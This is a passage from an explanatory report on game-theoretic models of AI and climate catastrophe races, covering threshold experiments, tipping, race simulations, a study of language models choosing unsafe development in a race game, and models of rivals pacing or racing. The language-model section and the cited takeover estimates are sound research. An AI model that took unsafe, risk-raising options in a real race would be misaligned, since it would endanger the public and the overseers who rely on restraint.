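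Players do even worse when they don't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues), an earlier version of the European study, describes the harm from this uncertainty as particularly severe. It also found that groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

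### Can an early warning rescue cooperation?

If uncertainty about the threshold causes the trouble, better information should help. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this by surprising some of their groups halfway through the game with a narrower range. The experiment had 240 participants in groups of six, with ten groups for each version:

| What the groups knew about the threshold | Average total given | Chance of avoiding the loss |
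|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Its effect on the chance of avoiding the loss was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten groups per version. The vaguer warning brought no benefit. Groups gave slightly more, but the warning ruled out the low thresholds they might have met by luck. A total of $109 would be enough 46% of the time if the threshold lies between $0 and $240, but only 35% of the time if it lies between $84 and $156.

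Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Any group could have removed all risk by giving $132 ($22 per member), but only two of the ten did. The other eight accepted a substantial risk of losing 90% of their remaining money to save a few dollars.

Real warnings may be less precise than this. Some complex systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and scientists hope to use this as a signal. Barrett notes that the signal can miss a real threshold or indicate one that doesn't exist. It also appears only when the threshold is near, and by then stopping may be very expensive or impossible. He advises negotiators to look for measures that work without a known threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg cite as an example the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions to penalise countries directly.

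### When the threshold is one of AI capability

In most of these experiments, the players knew the range in which the danger point could lie, whereas AI developers disagree about the range itself. Their situation is closer to the version in which nobody knew the probabilities, where groups did particularly badly.

There may also be no threshold at all. By itself, this doubt acts like uncertainty about the damage. If there is a 70% chance that a threshold of exactly 100 units exists, a player who falls short still faces an expected loss of 35 to save at most 10. But if the threshold could also lie anywhere from 80 to 120, doubt about its existence lowers the value of a unit from 1.25 to 0.875, and full restraint, which would be an equilibrium under either doubt alone, no longer is.

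The danger may instead rise smoothly with capability, with no sudden jump. Perfect knowledge would then not create a coordination game, because a small step forward would add only a small risk. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) find in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* that the shape of the curve relating contributions to risk strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

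The most important difference is that restraint adds up in the climate games, whereas the leading developer may be able to cross an AI threshold alone. Suppose that ten developers are at the same level, and that any one of them gains 1, at its rivals' expense, for each unit of capability by which it pulls ahead. If anyone reaches the threshold, a catastrophe follows and each developer loses 50. If the threshold lies between 80 and 120, each step beyond 80 adds 1.25 to the developer's expected loss, so all of them can stop at 80. If it lies between 50 and 150, a step adds only 0.5, and each developer wants to move ahead. The critical width is again 50.

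One dissenter can do more damage among the developers than in the climate game. In the climate game with a range of 80 to 120, a player who supplies nothing leaves the group 12 units short. The other nine can close the gap by supplying 13.3 units each, and they have reason to, since each extra unit is worth 1.25 to them. Among the developers, nine cannot make up for a tenth that goes to 120, perhaps because it wrongly believes in the wider range. Barrett's treaty fails among developers for the same reason, because it relies on the parties doing most of the work themselves and leaving the rest to whoever refuses to join.

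The experiments suggest that the most useful warning would show precisely where the danger begins. Tan predicted that an AI accident would not stop a race merely by making catastrophe look worse. In the threshold model, a worse catastrophe does help, because it raises the critical width. Evidence about where the danger begins can also restore cooperation by narrowing the range, but only if it is precise and developers believe it. In the laboratory, every player received the same warning from an experimenter with no stake in the result. A leading AI developer might be the only one to see the first signs of danger, and its rivals would have reason to distrust its warning.

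## Can a few actors tip the rest toward safety or toward danger?

A developer whose warnings nobody trusts may still influence its rivals through its own conduct. In behavioural tipping, a change by a few actors makes the same change worthwhile for all the rest. (A danger threshold is a different kind of tipping point because it lies in the technology.) Behavioural tipping can happen because each actor's precautions become more valuable as others take precautions, or because actors copy whoever is doing well.

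### Precaution that covers only one's own failures

An airline can screen the bags its passengers check in, but airlines hardly ever rescreen bags from connecting flights. According to *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 began its journey on another airline in Malta. Economists use the term interdependent security for situations like this, where an actor's precautions protect it against its own failures but not against those of others.

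Suppose that an actor without precaution fails with probability p and then loses L. Precaution removes that risk completely. But each other actor without precaution has a chance q of causing a failure that ruins this one as well. If k others take no precaution and failures are independent, the actor escapes all of theirs with probability (1 − q)^k. Its chance of survival is therefore (1 − q)^k if it takes precautions, and (1 − p)(1 − q)^k if it does not. The difference is p(1 − q)^k, so precaution is worth

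pL(1 − q)^k.

An actor gains less from its own care as k, the number of careless neighbours, grows, because it can only lose what others' failures have not already destroyed. An actor surrounded by careless neighbours gains little, since they will probably ruin it anyway.

Take five actors with pL = 10 and q = 20%, and let precaution cost 7:

| Others without precaution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
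| Value of precaution | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

An actor gives up 7 to take precautions. It gains 10 from them if everyone else takes precautions too, but only 4.1 if nobody else does. Universal precaution and universal carelessness are therefore both Nash equilibria.

### Three investors who move two others

Now suppose three of the five commit to precaution. Each of the other two then has at most one careless neighbour, so precaution is worth at least 8 to it, and both invest. Two committed investors would not be enough, because the other three could each still face two careless neighbours, and precaution would then be worth only 6.4.

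But the three would not start one by one if each counted only on those who had already invested. The first would lose 2.9, the second 1.9 and the third 0.6. A government could cover these losses with a total subsidy of about 5.4. It could stop paying once all five had invested, because precaution would then be worth 10 to each of them.

A binding commitment can replace the subsidy. Suppose p is also 20%, so that L is 50 and any failure ruins everyone. This is the rule of independent chances with a cost added for precaution. If nobody invests, each actor expects to lose 33.6. If three sign a contract that binds them all to invest, the other two follow, and each of the five pays 7 and faces no further risk. No actor gains by staying out and letting the others do the work, because the two that follow also pay 7. However, each signatory needs to be sure of the other two.

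The third investor might even invest without a contract. Once two others have committed, it loses 0.6 by investing if nobody follows. But if it can count on the last two to see its investment and follow, it invests 7 to avoid an expected loss of 24.4. Hirshleifer's islanders, who build one after another, follow the same reasoning, which requires each actor to see earlier investments and anticipate later ones.

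### Why danger may need fewer actors than safety

Tipping also works toward danger. If all five actors take precautions and one stops, the rest continue, since precaution is still worth 8 to them. If two stop, its value falls to 6.4 and the other three stop as well. Two actors can therefore end precaution in this group, although it took three to start it. In a group of 20 with the same numbers, it takes 18 committed actors to start precaution, but two dropouts are still enough to end it.

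The balance depends on how easily one actor's failure spreads. The table keeps five actors, pL at 10 and the cost at 7:

| Chance that a careless actor ruins another | Committed investors who bring in the rest | Dropouts who make the rest give up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 1 | 4 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 |
| 35% or more | 4 | 1 |

If safety requires 100% of actors to comply, the game is a strict weakest-link game. A few actors can then tip the group toward danger but not toward safety, because early movers gain nothing from partial compliance.

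Competition makes tipping harder still. Actors in the interdependent security model don't compete, so a careful actor loses only the cost of its precaution. If caution also reduced a developer's expected winnings by 2, its total cost would be 9, and the last of the five developers would follow only after the other four had committed. If the total cost exceeded 10, no one else would follow, however many had already committed.

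### Which actors have the most influence?

So far, every actor has posed the same danger. Heal and Kunreuther also consider actors who differ, and call the smallest group able to tip the rest a minimal critical coalition. In one of their examples, three computers share a network. Protecting either of the first two costs 85 and would save 100 if the others were safe. A virus spreads from either of these two to the others with a probability of 10%, and from the third with a probability of 50%.

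If no other computer is protected, protection is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 to the owner of each of the first two computers, so neither owner buys it. If the third computer is protected, the value rises to 90 and both owners buy it. Protecting the first computer instead would raise the value for the second computer's owner only to 50. Persuading the most dangerous actor therefore helps most, but that actor may need outside pressure because its own costs can be too high for it to act voluntarily.

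Protection can also spread in a cascade, in which each change triggers the next. If protection costs the second computer 95 instead of 85, protecting the third makes protection worthwhile only for the first. Once the first is protected, the value of protection for the second rises from 90 to 100, which exceeds its cost, so the second is protected too.

When each actor is equally likely to harm any of the others, a minimal critical coalition always consists of the actors who pose the greatest danger to the rest. *Interdependent Security*, a more general paper by Heal and Kunreuther, finds that the smallest such coalition is also the cheapest way to reach the better equilibrium.

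How much harm one failure can do also matters. A bomb destroys only one aircraft, so when the fixed danger from one airline is spread over many others, each faces only a small part of it. If an airline faces a total chance of 20% from all the others together, a precaution that would be worth 10 without that danger is still worth at least 8, however many airlines there are. A catastrophe for everyone is more like a computer virus, which can damage every computer it reaches, so each additional careless computer is a new threat to all. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in an earlier paper also called *Interdependent Security*, point out that the incentive to protect oneself can then approach zero as the number of unprotected actors grows.

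Deliberate attackers can make tipping easier. Burglars and terrorists prefer weak targets, so as others improve their security, those who remain unprotected become more likely to be attacked. Their risk of an accident does not rise in this way.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

Actors may also change course by copying others who do better, without calculating anything. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates an AI race in which 100 virtual developers behave this way and compete in pairs. A safe developer pays 1 per round for precautions and needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast. Each round, the two share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie.

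In each round, outsiders may discover that a developer is being unsafe, and that developer then earns nothing from the round. A developer that is unsafe in every round also has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff per round with another's, and the larger the other's advantage, the more likely it is to adopt the other's strategy. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

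### Near and distant prizes

If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market hardly matters. Write B for the prize and s for the speed of unsafe development. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per round, and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − r)sB/2W. Joint safety is better for both when

r > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33% at a speed of 1.5. But imitation favours safety only when

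r > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78%. The gap arises because an unsafe developer takes the entire prize from a safe rival. If it races once against each type and escapes disaster, it wins one and a half prizes, while a safe developer in the same two races wins half a prize. For risks between 33% and 78%, developers therefore copy each other into an outcome that is worse for all of them. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 94%.

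Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk of disaster is below 33%. That conclusion depends on their use of average payoffs per round, which favors unsafe developers because they finish sooner. This measure suits a series of products, where a company that finishes one early can start on the next. In a single race, two safe developers would be certain to share the prize, while two unsafe ones would share it only if they avoided disaster. The safe pair would therefore win more of the prize on average, however small the risk.

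If the race takes a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care about the market. Detection then matters because an unsafe developer that is caught loses its market share. With no chance of detection, imitation favours always-safe over always-unsafe developers only if the risk of disaster is above 64%. With a 50% chance of detection in every round, it favours them at any level of risk. In a short race, developers have little reason to fear losing a few rounds of sales when they might win the prize.

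Caution can even spread too far when the end of the race is far off. If unsafe behavior is never detected, conditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%, although average payoffs would be higher if everyone were unsafe until the risk reached 50%. Han and colleagues suggest regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

### Influence through connections

In these simulations any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the same race on networks, where developers compete with and imitate only their neighbours. The results barely change on a grid where everyone has four neighbours, but they change considerably on a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many connections and most developers have few. There, unsafe development becomes much less common when the prize is near, though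 it does not disappear.

In a network with hubs, a small group of them can tip many other developers. When the simulation forced the best-connected developers to always act safely, safety rose sharply as the hubs were converted and levelled off soon after. When the prize was distant, committing a single developer at the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make every developer act safely. This had the same effect in cases where the model counts risk-taking as beneficial.

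Hubs have this influence because the simulation adds up what a developer earns from all its races. A hub takes part in many, so it often looks more successful than its neighbours, and they copy it. Dividing each developer's total by its number of connections gave results close to those for the grid. The finding is therefore most relevant to an industry in which a few companies compete in many markets and smaller ones follow their example. It is less relevant to a few leading developers who all compete directly with each other, since none of them is a hub for the rest.

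### When the disaster strikes only the risk-taker

Neither of these imitation models is a single-defector model, because a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. This gives every developer a selfish reason to be cautious, and it lets safe developers pull ahead when unsafe ones fail.

Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also wipes out the earnings of a safe rival in the same race. This makes little difference when the prize is near, because a safe developer that loses the race has earned almost nothing anyway, but it helps unsafe development spread when the prize is distant. Without detection, the risk needed for conditionally safe developers to displace unsafe ones rises from 25% to 50%. A loss that hits both rivals no longer puts the careless one at a disadvantage, much as catastrophe cancels out of the choice in Tan's model.

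Even in that version, the harm stays within one race, so the other developers survive and can copy someone more careful. A catastrophe for everyone would leave no one to learn from it, so imitation could spread caution only if developers saw smaller accidents or saw careful developers succeed commercially.

### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play a race of this kind, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both members of a pair chose safe or unsafe development and then saw what the other had done. A safe choice earned 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever had advanced further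 won 100 points.

Only the winner risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

The data did not support the experimenters' predictions that people would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that those who liked risk would be less safe. The rules may explain why a high maximum deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize, and even at the 90% maximum, that round carries only a 10% risk. The expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 if both stay safe throughout.

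People seemed to respond more to each other. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads, but the experimenters looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed, and both players' choices depended on everything that had happened before. In another regression, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate was much smaller and just missed the usual 5% level of significance.

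The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The relationship did not hold after a player's own unsafe choice. The experiment included no players who had committed to safety, so it cannot show whether a few such players would have changed the behaviour of others.

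### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares 340 of these human records with 420 from seven language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model supplied 60 records from races against itself. The table shows how often the players chose unsafe development in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
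| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages can behave differently. A program grouped the records by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with safe choices on each side. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. The gap in the race was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano, as was the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

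Instructions could also reverse how a model responded to its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it was unsafe 63% of the time when it led and 50% when it was last.

These results apply to particular models and prompts, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices in some versions depended on which letter stood for the safe option.

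## Can rivals slow down or stop without an outside enforcer?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied how close rivals can come to a pause without such an agreement in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026).

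Both papers model two firms that see each other's moves and can respond immediately. No court, treaty or regulator makes them hold back. In the July model a firm can only stop for good, while in the September model it can slow down, pause and start again.

### Plans that hold at every point

A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose a firm threatens to race into disaster unless its rival stops. If the rival believes the threat and stops, neither firm gains by changing its plan, even though the first firm would never want to carry out its threat.

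A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats that a firm would not want to carry out when the time came. Each firm's plan must be a best reply to the other's from every point the game could reach, including points that neither firm expects to reach.

A Markov-perfect equilibrium also requires that plans depend only on the present state of the game, not on how the firms got there. In the September model, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the progress of safety work. A firm can respond to a rival that is ahead, but it cannot punish one that cheated last year and is now level again.

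### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that start with the same level of technology and advance at the same speed until they stop. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped, after which they keep earning from their technology. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

A firm that advances slightly raises all its later profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing them. If the gain is 80% per unit of technology, advancing is worthwhile when the hazard is 50% but not when it is 90%. The ceiling is the point where gain and hazard are equal for a firm that is level with its rival.

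No subgame-perfect equilibrium takes the technology past this ceiling. The proof works backwards from the last firm still moving:

1. Suppose one firm has already stopped and the other reaches the ceiling alone. The model assumes that a firm gains no more from progress when its rival is behind than when the two are level. At the ceiling the hazard already matches the gain of a level firm, so the remaining firm stops at once.
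2. Suppose instead that both firms reach the ceiling and plan to go on. If one of them stops, the other sees this and is now the only firm still moving. By step 1, it stops too. The firm that stopped first is still level with its rival and faces no further danger.
3. Going on is worse than this. The most a firm could hope for by going on is that its rival stays where it is, and even then the hazard outweighs the gain. So each firm would rather stop, and the plan to go on is not an equilibrium.

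The same reasoning works for more than two firms. Each firm that stops at the ceiling can count on the next to see it and stop too, until only one firm is left, and that firm prefers to stop anyway.

There is also a lower bound, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The paper calls such a firm a monopolist. The last firm to stop always has a rival at or past the starting point, so it gains at least as much from progress as the monopolist would and has no reason to stop sooner. The firms also cannot agree to stop together below this bound, because each would do better to continue once the other had stopped.

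### A contest in numbers

One of the paper's examples is a contest for market share. Suppose that a firm with technology x₁, facing a rival with technology x₂, earns

e^(0.3x₁) · e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)).

The first factor is the size of the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology, and the rest is the firm's share of it. The proportional gain from progress is then 0.3 plus the rival's share, or 0.8 when the two firms are equally advanced. Let the hazard be 0.2e^(0.4x), where x is the technology level of the more advanced firm, so that the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises with x.

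The hazard reaches 0.8 at x = 3.47, which is the ceiling. A firm whose rival is stuck at zero would stop at 1.91. The table adds the point at which the two firms would stop if they could bind themselves to stop together:

| Stopping point | Technology reached | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping point | 1.01 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

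The firms do stop without an enforcer, but dangerously late. At the best joint stopping point the hazard is only 0.3, while a firm that continued alone would gain 0.8, mostly by taking market share from its rival. Competition for market share accounts for the entire difference, since all three stopping points would be 1.01 if each firm always had half the market.

The model can have several equilibria between the two bounds. In some, one firm stops early and the other continues but stops before the ceiling. In the rest, both stop together at the ceiling. The paper also constructs an equilibrium in which one firm is expected to stop first. In a contest this sharp, both firms end up at the ceiling in that equilibrium.

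The ceiling also depends on the source of profit. In another example, two firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs. With a constant hazard of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.59 if the highest price any buyer would pay is five times the firms' initial cost per unit. If that price is only three times the cost, the ceiling rises to 1.10. Firms with higher margins have less to gain from progress relative to what they could lose, so they stop sooner.

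### If the danger outlasts the race

The ceiling depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. In the variant of *Racing to Ruin* where the hazard stays at the highest level reached, advancing costs a firm only the increase in risk. The firm stops when the proportional gain from progress is no more than

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the hazard, λ′ the rate at which it rises with technology, and r the rate at which the firm discounts future profits.

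In the contest above, this expression is always below 0.4, however high the hazard is, while the gain for firms that are level with each other is 0.8, so the ceiling disappears. Greater danger can even prolong the race, because firms that expect to be ruined soon anyway have little left to protect. If the hazard is higher by the same amount at every level of technology, λ rises but λ′ does not, so the expression falls.

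The firms also cannot do better than the ceiling because stopping is permanent. A firm that stopped at 1.01 could never restart to punish a rival that continued. The September model removes this restriction.

### When firms can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety work raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds that level, so two firms that stay at the safe level by both advancing at speed g run no risk.

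Firm 1 has capability A₁ and earns

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

per unit of time, where A₂ is its rival's capability and α > β > 0. Each unit of its own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. If both advance together, both profits grow, because α is larger. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits forever.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other and exactly at the safe level. If they pace forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without risk. The value of this to each firm, per unit of its current profit, is

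P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard rises as they pull away from safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing hazard in a single number, the effective hazard λₑ. It is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as the actual hazard does. The value of racing is then

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λₑ).

The effective hazard determines which of the two patterns can be a Markov-perfect equilibrium:

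- If λₑ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps the two firms pacing forever.
- If λₑ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λₑ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Both cutoffs come from comparing the danger with the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, so the net cost is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In the middle region, the danger justifies slowing down together but not alone.

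### One level of danger, two outcomes

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. The table gives the values at three levels of effective hazard. The fourth column is for a firm at the safe level that is so far ahead that a racing rival would never catch up:

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing |
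| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 16% more to each firm than racing. But if a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gets more from racing (0.345) than from pacing (0.333), even if it has a long lead.

These rates are per unit of time, but the model doesn't specify how long a unit is. If the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, a unit is ten years and a hazard of 0.9 is 9% a year. Racing at that constant hazard would mean a 59% chance of catastrophe within ten years. The two cutoffs correspond to ten-year chances of 39% and 63%.

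Pacing holds at 0.9 because a firm that breaks away gains almost nothing. Its rival sees the move and races after it, which adds no danger while the rival is behind. The first firm therefore never builds up a lead, and if it keeps racing, it gets 0.345 instead of 0.40.

This may explain the contrast with Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a pre-emptive race is the dominant result when two states are nearly level. In that model, each state chooses a policy once, and a small advantage can decide a close contest. When rivals can respond to each other immediately, being level makes restraint easier to sustain, because neither can get ahead by abandoning it.

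### Why a lone slowdown can fail

Racing is also stable at 0.9. If the firms are level and one slows down, the other becomes the leader, so the slower firm gives up profit without reducing the danger.

A firm that is ahead can at least reduce the danger for a while. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader at the safe level with capability 0.2, whose rival is at 0.1. The leader paces until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time, or two years on the scale above. What this is worth depends on what happens next:

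| Leader's choice | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Races from the start | 0.345 |
| Paces, but the rival keeps racing after it catches up | 0.340 |
| Paces, and the rival paces too after it catches up | 0.370 |

If the rival is certain to keep racing, slowing down is a small loss for the leader, which gets two safe years but loses its lead and has to start racing again. The loss is small because the leader can see what the rival does and change course. If the rival would join in, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety and is well worth it. With these numbers, the leader should try slowing down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in.

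Firms also have to start pacing early enough. Suppose the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as capability exceeds the safe level and then stays there. Two firms that have raced for less than about 15 months beyond the safe level do best to pause until safety catches up. After that, the pause would have to be so long that they earn more by racing on, even if they can decide jointly, because their profits would not grow during the pause and the danger would continue until it ended.

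### The threat of a race

Firms could also base their plans on each other's past actions, which a Markov-perfect equilibrium rules out. The simplest such plan is a grim trigger, in which each firm paces as long as both have always paced and races forever after either one stops pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh prove for a wide range of profit functions that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing from a level start is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every level of capability. The limit on the hazard makes the threat to race credible, because below it a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race too.

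Cooperation between the firms can still be unsafe. If a firm's profits grow fast enough with its own progress (α exceeds r plus the hazard), the middle region has an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development, each allowing the other its turn in exchange for one later. Both expect higher profits than they would from pacing, but the public faces a danger that pacing would have avoided. This cannot happen in the worked example, because r alone is larger than α.

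### What makes pacing easier

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger, faster safety work and more patient firms all favour pacing.

Greater danger does so by lowering the value of racing, as the table above shows. Pacing along the safe level carries no risk, so its value does not change.

Faster safety work can make pacing possible without ruling out a race. It lets firms grow more quickly while they pace, so they give up less by not racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safe level, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when g is below 0.1, both are between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is above 0.55. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, faster safety work also slows the buildup of danger when firms race. With the same profits and discount rate, racing then remains an equilibrium at any g below 1 if each unit of excess capability adds no more than 4 to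 the hazard.

Patience matters only if the hazard keeps rising, because the worst danger then comes late in the race and a patient firm gives it more weight. In one of the paper's examples, each unit of excess capability adds 6.41 to the hazard, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9 when r is 3. If r were 2, the effective hazard would be 1.12 and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium. If r were 10, it would be 0.33 and pacing would no longer be possible.

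### When danger looks small

At an effective hazard of 0.3, each firm's payoff is 0.435 if both race and 0.40 if both pace. A firm can guarantee itself at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival cannot overtake it, so the danger is the same as in a joint race and its own profits are at least as high. Neither firm will therefore accept permanent pacing, whatever the other threatens.

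That still leaves other arrangements, such as taking turns. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms starting level at the safe level will race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if, in addition,

r + λₑ > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

Under this condition, the firms discount the future so heavily that no arrangement gives them more in total than racing does. Since each firm can secure its racing value alone, neither accepts anything else. With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 5. In the worked example r is 3, so the condition fails. At a hazard of 0.3, it would hold if r were above 4.7. When the condition fails, permanent pacing is still impossible, but the proof doesn't rule out a mixture of racing and restraint.

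The firms act on what they believe the hazard to be. If the true hazard is 0.9 but both believe it is 0.3, they race, even though pacing would be an equilibrium if they knew the true hazard.

### Two firms and a known hazard

Both models assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it, but published estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Gan cites medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, 25% from Samotsvety Forecasting for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and 75% from the AI Futures Project for development at full speed. If each of these were the chance of catastrophe in a ten-year race between the firms in the worked example, the survey medians and the Samotsvety estimate would fall in the region where pacing is impossible, and the AI Futures Project estimate would fall in the region where constant racing is impossible. The comparison is rough because the estimates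 refer to different periods and conditions. Gan points out that the risk at full speed should be higher than an estimate, like Samotsvety's, that doesn't assume full speed.

If the firms disagree about the hazard, one firm's optimism is enough to start a race, as in the two-by-two game. For example, when one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.9, both race.

The September model also requires both firms to know the safe level, since pacing is risk-free only if they stay at or below it. The threshold experiments suggest that people may cooperate less well when they know the danger point only roughly.

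The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* depends less on the assumption of two firms, since the proof extends to larger groups, but its level changes with the number of firms. In the market-share contest with five evenly matched firms, each has four fifths of the market left to win, so the proportional gain from progress rises from 0.8 to 1.1. The ceiling rises from 3.47 to 4.26 and the chance of catastrophe from 78% to 89%. The first firm to stop also has to count on four others to reason correctly and follow, one after another. In the minimum-effort experiments, groups of that size rarely coordinated as well as pairs.

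### Catastrophe as lost profit

The firms in these models care about a catastrophe only because it would end their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

A small amount of such concern would be enough in the worked example. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing becomes the better choice once the people who run each firm count the harm to everybody else as an additional loss worth more than about 2.7 years of the firm's current profits. That is very little for a disaster that kills large numbers of people, and governments might value the harm much more highly.

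The models can also be too optimistic because they treat every catastrophe as the end of both firms. A disaster that killed many people but left the firms in business would deter them less, unless they cared about the victims or expected to be punished.

### Why catastrophe deters here but not in Tan's model

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a shared catastrophe does not deter rivals because the harm cancels out when they compare their options. Tan claims that this applies to any race in which the rivals share a risk of catastrophe and only the winner gets a large prize.

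The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the rival. In Tan's comparison, a state that waits faces the same probability of total loss as one that deploys, because its rival will deploy anyway. In the September model, a firm's restraint can reduce the danger, because its rival may hold back as long as the firm does. The choice is then between racing together and pacing together, and the risk of catastrophe lowers the expected payoff of racing only.

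If a firm is convinced that its rival will race whatever happens, the cancellation applies again. Two evenly matched firms at a hazard of 0.9 can therefore be stuck in a race even though pacing is also an equilibrium.

Rivals can respond to each other in time only if progress is gradual. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a small lead adds a little profit and a little danger, so the other firm can respond before much has changed. In Tan's model, states compete to make a single deployment that wins almost the whole prize. If one state is about to deploy, its rival will have no later chance to punish it, so a promise to respond in kind does not deter it.

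## How quickly must a secret defection be detected?

In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's September model, rivals see each other's moves immediately. Real rivals take time to learn that an actor has changed course, and this delay is called the detection lag. A secret defection benefits the actor if the gain during the lag outweighs the loss after it.

Suppose that two rivals each earn C a year while both hold back and R a year while both race. A secret defector earns T a year until the other finds out and starts racing too. With a lag of L years and a discount rate of r, neither gains by defecting as long as

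(T − C)(1 − e^(−rL)) ≤ (C − R)e^(−rL).

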